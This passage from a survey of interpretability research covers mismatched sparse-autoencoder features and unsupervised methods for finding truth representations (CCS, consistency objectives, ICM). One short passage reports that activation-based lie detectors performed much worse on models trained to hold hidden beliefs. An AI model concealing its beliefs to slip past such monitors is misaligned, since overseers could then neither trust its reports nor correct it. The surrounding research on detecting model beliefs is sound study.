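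Other features did not match the concepts they were named after. The "references to coffee" feature in layer 29 fires on "coffin". It responds to the token "coff" but not to "coffee", which is a separate token. Strongly lowering this feature made the model complete a sentence about five people at a funeral with "casket" instead of its usual "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" fired on "morsel" and "morals", and raising it made the model write "morning" more often. A feature supposedly about exposure to hazards also fired on the exposure of a photograph.

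Related features were hard to tell apart. More than 150 features across the network had labels that mentioned coffee, and five of these were in layer 18. For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "barista" and "latte art" for the one about cafés. Only two of the five lists got their strongest response from the intended feature. The list for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", which included "Merlot" and "Pinot Noir", got its strongest response from a feature for coffee-related experiences.

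Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions can't be used to distinguish the features. This is a little too strong, since the café feature did stand out on its own list. The test also gave the terms without context, which put the wine-and-coffee feature at a disadvantage. That feature fired after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone, so it does differ from its neighbours, though not in the way its label suggests.

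Steering was sensitive to strength, as three of their examples show.

| Feature's label | Start of the text | Without steering | With the feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |

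Features with the same label also behaved differently. Three features in different layers were labelled "references to coffee". At strength 5, the one in layer 6 produced a jumble of coffee words, the one in layer 19 produced a fluent paragraph about coffee, and the one in layer 29 did not change the favourite drink from a margarita.

These are single texts of 70 tokens, generated with some randomness. A small change that had nothing to do with tennis might also have turned baseball into soccer. Comparing the probabilities of "tennis" and "soccer" before and after steering would be a better test. Ronge and colleagues picked examples to show that failures exist, so we can't tell from their results how common failures are. But they reasonably argue that a safety tool shouldn't fail in ways this easy to find.

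### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Perhaps we should expect features to match familiar concepts less closely. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are poor tools for acting on concepts already specified, but good for finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify.

The negative evidence comes from two large comparisons. One used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features had no advantage over classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce or some were mislabeled. The other comparison used 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAE features at making a model write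 about a chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues think the detection results are unsurprising, because an SAE computes its features from the activations and loses some information.

One of their positive examples uses news headlines and the attention each received. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, select the features that best predict attention, and ask a language model to label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five researchers ran that study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

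Their other example concerns how a language model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments that altered its internal states supported this. They used a method closely related to the SAE.

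Peng, Movva and colleagues explain that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection because researchers can check a discovery afterwards. If the "protest" feature misses some headlines about protests, researchers can still collect all such headlines and see how many readers the headlines attracted. In detection, every miss is an error in the final result.

Checking features after finding them is a good defence against false leads but not against omissions. In the task with Mary and John, someone using an SAE to learn what the attention head relied on would have found many of the answers but hardly any of the repeated names. Checking the features they found would not have revealed that most of the repeated names were missing.

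The two successes also support different accounts of what makes a feature right. The headline study's hypothesis is about readers, so the study would be just as useful if the embedding model had no variable for protests. This fits the view that a decomposition is good only relative to some purpose. The claim about rhymes is about the model itself and needed support from interventions.

### Three readings of a mismatch

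When a feature doesn't match its concept, the dictionary may be wrong, with the SAE having missed or distorted the network's variable for the concept. The network may instead lack the concept and use some other variable, or it may misapply the concept, as in the case of the cow at night. A low score for matching the concept doesn't show which of these is true.

The dictionary is clearly at fault in the cases of "short" and the repeated names, since interventions showed that the network used the information. The coffin case is harder to diagnose. Llama has at least some concept of coffee, since the layer 18 feature behaves much as a coffee feature should and seven other features in layer 29 have labels that mention coffee. We need to find out what the feature in the coffin case stands for.

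Suppose first that the feature stands for coffee and fires on "coffin" by mistake. The mistake is plausible because Llama processes text from left to right. When it reaches "coff", only the earlier context can show whether the word will be "coffee" or "coffin". If this reading is correct, the feature should raise the probability the model gives to words about coffee after "coff", even in a text about a funeral, and lowering its activation should make "coffin" easier to predict.

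The evidence so far suggests that the feature does not represent coffee. Lowering it made the model avoid "coffin", and it would be strange for a coffee variable not to activate on the word "coffee". But a strong edit can have side effects, so it would help to lower one of the other coffee features in layer 29 by the same amount. If the model still writes "coffin", the effect is specific to this feature.

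On the second reading, the network has a variable here for words that begin with "coff", not one for coffee, so the dictionary feature is correct and only its label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues lean towards this reading, which explains why lowering the feature produced "casket". Both readings explain why raising the feature strongly made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, since coffee is the obvious drink that begins with those letters. Raising the feature in the sentence about the funeral would better distinguish the two readings, because a variable for "coff" should make "coffin" more likely there, while a variable for coffee should make the model mention coffee.

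If the dictionary is wrong, layer 29 might have separate variables for coffee and coffins, which the SAE has merged because both are active on "coff". Raising the merged feature at the funeral could also favour "coffin", so that experiment wouldn't rule this out. Researchers could instead use the averaging method of Makelov and colleagues. They would collect sentences whose context makes clear which word is coming, then average the activations on "coff" separately for cafés and funerals. The difference between the averages might represent what distinguishes coffee from coffins, and what they have in common might represent "coff".

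Researchers could then test each part on its own. If swapping the part that differs makes the model complete "coff" as "coffin" in a sentence about a café, later layers use that distinction. If the common part has no effect by itself, the SAE has probably merged two variables. But if adding the common part makes words beginning with "coff" more likely in any context, "coff" is a network variable too, even though few people would have listed it as a concept in advance.

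## Whether logical consistency can single out a representation of truth

Truth has unusually clear logical relations. For example, exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Since 2022, researchers have used such rules to look for a representation of truth inside language models without labelling which statements are true. They look for a single direction in the activations rather than a whole dictionary of features, so their results can't show which dictionary is right. But truth is a favourable test for the coherence account because we can write down its logic exactly, which we can't do for "coffee". If logical relations don't pick out truth, relations among features are unlikely to pick out less orderly concepts.

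### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method intended to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false, perhaps because it is imitating a common misconception.

They turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from each "No" text. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training minimises the average of

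$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time. The second term, for confidence, discourages this because it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any general preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, while a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, but CCS stayed above 82%. So the direction CCS found didn't just represent what the model was about to write.

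CCS still needs some human input. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the correct labelling in principle, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are true but false if either is false. Someone also has to construct the pairs, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that even CCS needs data sets with clear positive and negative cases.

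### Other features that satisfy the loss

Suppose a character called Alice answers four questions and gets two wrong. The table compares a probe that tracks the truth with one that tracks Alice's opinion. Each pair of numbers is p⁺ and p⁻.

| Question | Correct answer | Alice's answer | Truth probe | Alice probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | yes | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | yes | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2 |
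| Is Paris in France? | yes | no | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Can penguins fly? | no | no | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 |

The loss for 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Swapping the two numbers changes neither term, so both probes have a loss of 0.05 on every question. All 16 ways of answering the four questions give this same loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe sorts them that way and has the lowest possible CCS loss. But a linear probe may not be able to produce every such sorting, and the proof doesn't show which probe training will find, so they tested what training finds in practice.

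Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Chinchilla judge whether film reviews were positive. In one experiment, they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The CCS probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. In another experiment, they ended each text with "Banana" or "Shed", also at random. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. This is surprising, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. To give them opposite values, a probe has to combine that word with the label, for instance by scoring "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed" as true.

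A subtler version of the experiment never stated Alice's opinion on the text being classified. Instead, the prompt included examples in which she classified most texts correctly but misclassified those about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on texts about companies while doing well on other topics. Probes trained with the correct answers worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the information that CCS missed.

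This probably happened because Alice's opinion was more prominent in the activations. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and another is +3 if Alice agrees with the statement and −3 if she doesn't. Both reverse sign between a statement and its negation, so the consistency term is zero for a probe along either one. But a probe of length one along the truth coordinate gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.07, while one along Alice's gives 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.002. Training can make the probe longer, but a probe along the truth coordinate would have to be three times as long as one along Alice's to give the same probabilities.

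In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from its confidence term, which pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. On statements about cities, full CCS was 99% accurate, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone 70%. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that CCS and PCA made similar predictions, although PCA ignores consistency. The success of CCS is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that consistency can single out a representation of truth.

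Schouten and Bloem recommend looking for directions along which the two activations in a pair nearly cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary along those directions. This method is about as accurate as CCS but, unlike CCS, doesn't depend on the random seed. It wouldn't help with Alice, because the pairs cancel out exactly along both coordinates. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately. If the groups follow Alice's opinion, normalising them should remove that opinion, but the most prominent remaining feature might not be truth.

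### Adding more logic

Truth has logical relations besides negation, so checking more of them might exclude opinions like Alice's. *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Hänni, 2023) generalises CCS in this way. Researchers would list some concepts, write down how they relate to one another, and search the model for features related in the same way. The proposal could also help with dictionaries. Hänni notes that even if we had a complete list of a model's features, we wouldn't automatically know which one detects dog snouts.

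Hänni compares the search to *Ramsification*, a way of defining a theory's new terms all at once. If a theory holds that electrons have charge and cause lightning, and that things with charge tickle you, then "electron" and "charge" mean whatever makes most of those claims true. Some very contrived meanings would probably fit too. Hänni suggests considering only features that a trained network has learned, since those are more likely to be natural concepts.

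Besides consistency under negation, we could require a representation of truth to obey the rules of inference, or the laws of probability if it measures degrees of belief. Consistency under negation allows all eight ways of calling the statements A, B and "A and B" true or false. The rule for "and" reduces these to four, one for each combination of A and B. If A and B are independent, more logic can't reduce them further, because each of the four describes a way the world could be. Mistaken beliefs that are consistent with one another will therefore pass every logical test.

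The old objection that many systems are coherent is a practical problem for language models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model predicting internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Burns had suggested there might be few enough truth-like features to check each one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

Hänni acknowledges a similar problem in the search for a model's preferences. The utility of an even chance of two prizes should be the average of their utilities. But the prize's expected weight is also the average of the two weights, so a feature for weight would satisfy the same equation. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make utility more prominent. Hänni's post proposes many such searches but reports no new experiments.

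### Four criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Researchers need settled facts to test this, but the settled facts that are true often share other properties too, such as being believed by most Westerners or being easy to verify online. One set of probes was over 80% accurate on common facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that this fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Some training on other negated sentences didn't fix the problem.

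Coherence requires consistency across rephrasings as well as logical consistency, and researchers can test it without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation shouldn't classify both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. Coherence alone is too weak to single out truth because popular belief can be roughly coherent too. CCS probes also weren't fully coherent, since they weren't robust when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations.

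Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic because it makes a representation useful to researchers. A direction that represents the language of a text could meet it without having anything to do with truth. Truth may also not be represented in a fully uniform way, since earlier work found different directions for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

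The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. If a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and then recommends a newspaper after researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", that is evidence of use. But language models also use features for grammar, which aren't beliefs, so use alone doesn't make a feature a belief. And because accurate beliefs can help a model lie or answer honestly, we can't predict what an edit should do unless we know which the model is doing.

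A feature might meet all four criteria and still not represent truth. For example, a feature for what most people believe could be accurate on settled facts, coherent, uniform and useful for predicting text. Testing on common misconceptions would distinguish it from a feature for truth, but only if someone supplied the correct answers.

A more recent method combines several of these criteria. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used correct answers to train a probe on activations from models asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.650 when the question ended in "incorrect". They then compared activations for the same input under different instructions. The differences lay mainly along a few directions, typically eight, and removing these from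 the probe raised the second score to 0.802. Adding the original probe's direction to the activations moved the models' verdicts towards "correct", while adding random directions had almost no effect. Consistency across instructions made the probe more reliable, but the correct answers used in training had already identified the concept.

Researchers may not be able to reliably read beliefs that a model hides. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie.

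### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM) looks for a set of labels instead of a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims and search for the set D of true-or-false labels with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I(D).$$

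Here P is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to label y for claim x after reading the other claims with their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true", and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Their example uses four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them approve of either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code, so their labels don't predict one another well. Of the other two, one approves of honesty and correct code, and the other approves of lying and cheating. These two are equally coherent, but the model gives the first a higher probability because of what it has already learned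 about harmlessness.

Trying every labelling would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It repairs contradictions as it goes and usually keeps only changes that raise the score. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on the resulting labels, with CCS probes for comparison.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
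|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| More helpful and harmless of two answers (Alpaca) | 53% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

ICM also reached about 80% at judging which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human judges.

Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which ICM should fail. They asked which of two poems was better and counted the one that mentioned the sun as correct. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the word "sun" would be consistent and follow a simple rule, but nothing in the model's concept of a good poem leads to that rule. They conclude that ICM can't bring out a concept unless it is already salient to the model.

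*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods like ICM can work without labels. It defines coherence as the joint log-probability of all the answers under a model, and argues that what the model learned in pretraining supplies the missing supervision. The theory predicts success when the probabilities the pretrained model assigns are close to the process that generated the correct answers. Logic allows one labelling for each way the world could be, but the model's probabilities favour some labellings over others because they were learned from text about the actual world. ICM's success therefore doesn't show that logical relations are enough to identify truth.

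These results should be read with caution. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K by using a model's own first answers with the contradictions removed. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule can leak answers. It requires responses with the same correct label to receive the same label, so one obviously false response can reveal the labels of the others. They also had trouble reproducing ICM, whose label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

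The weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS also appears on harder data sets. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about correctness, the output of nearly every method matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and a relative of ICM that takes less compute, but not ICM itself.

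A few outside labels can greatly improve accuracy. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to survey questions to infer how people with different backgrounds would answer. For the three groups with the lowest accuracy, the experimenters fixed four of the least certain answers to match human ones and ran the search again. Accuracy rose substantially, by 33% for Nigeria. One known match similarly helped ABSURDIST find the others. But the less accurate answers that ICM had found without help were more coherent.
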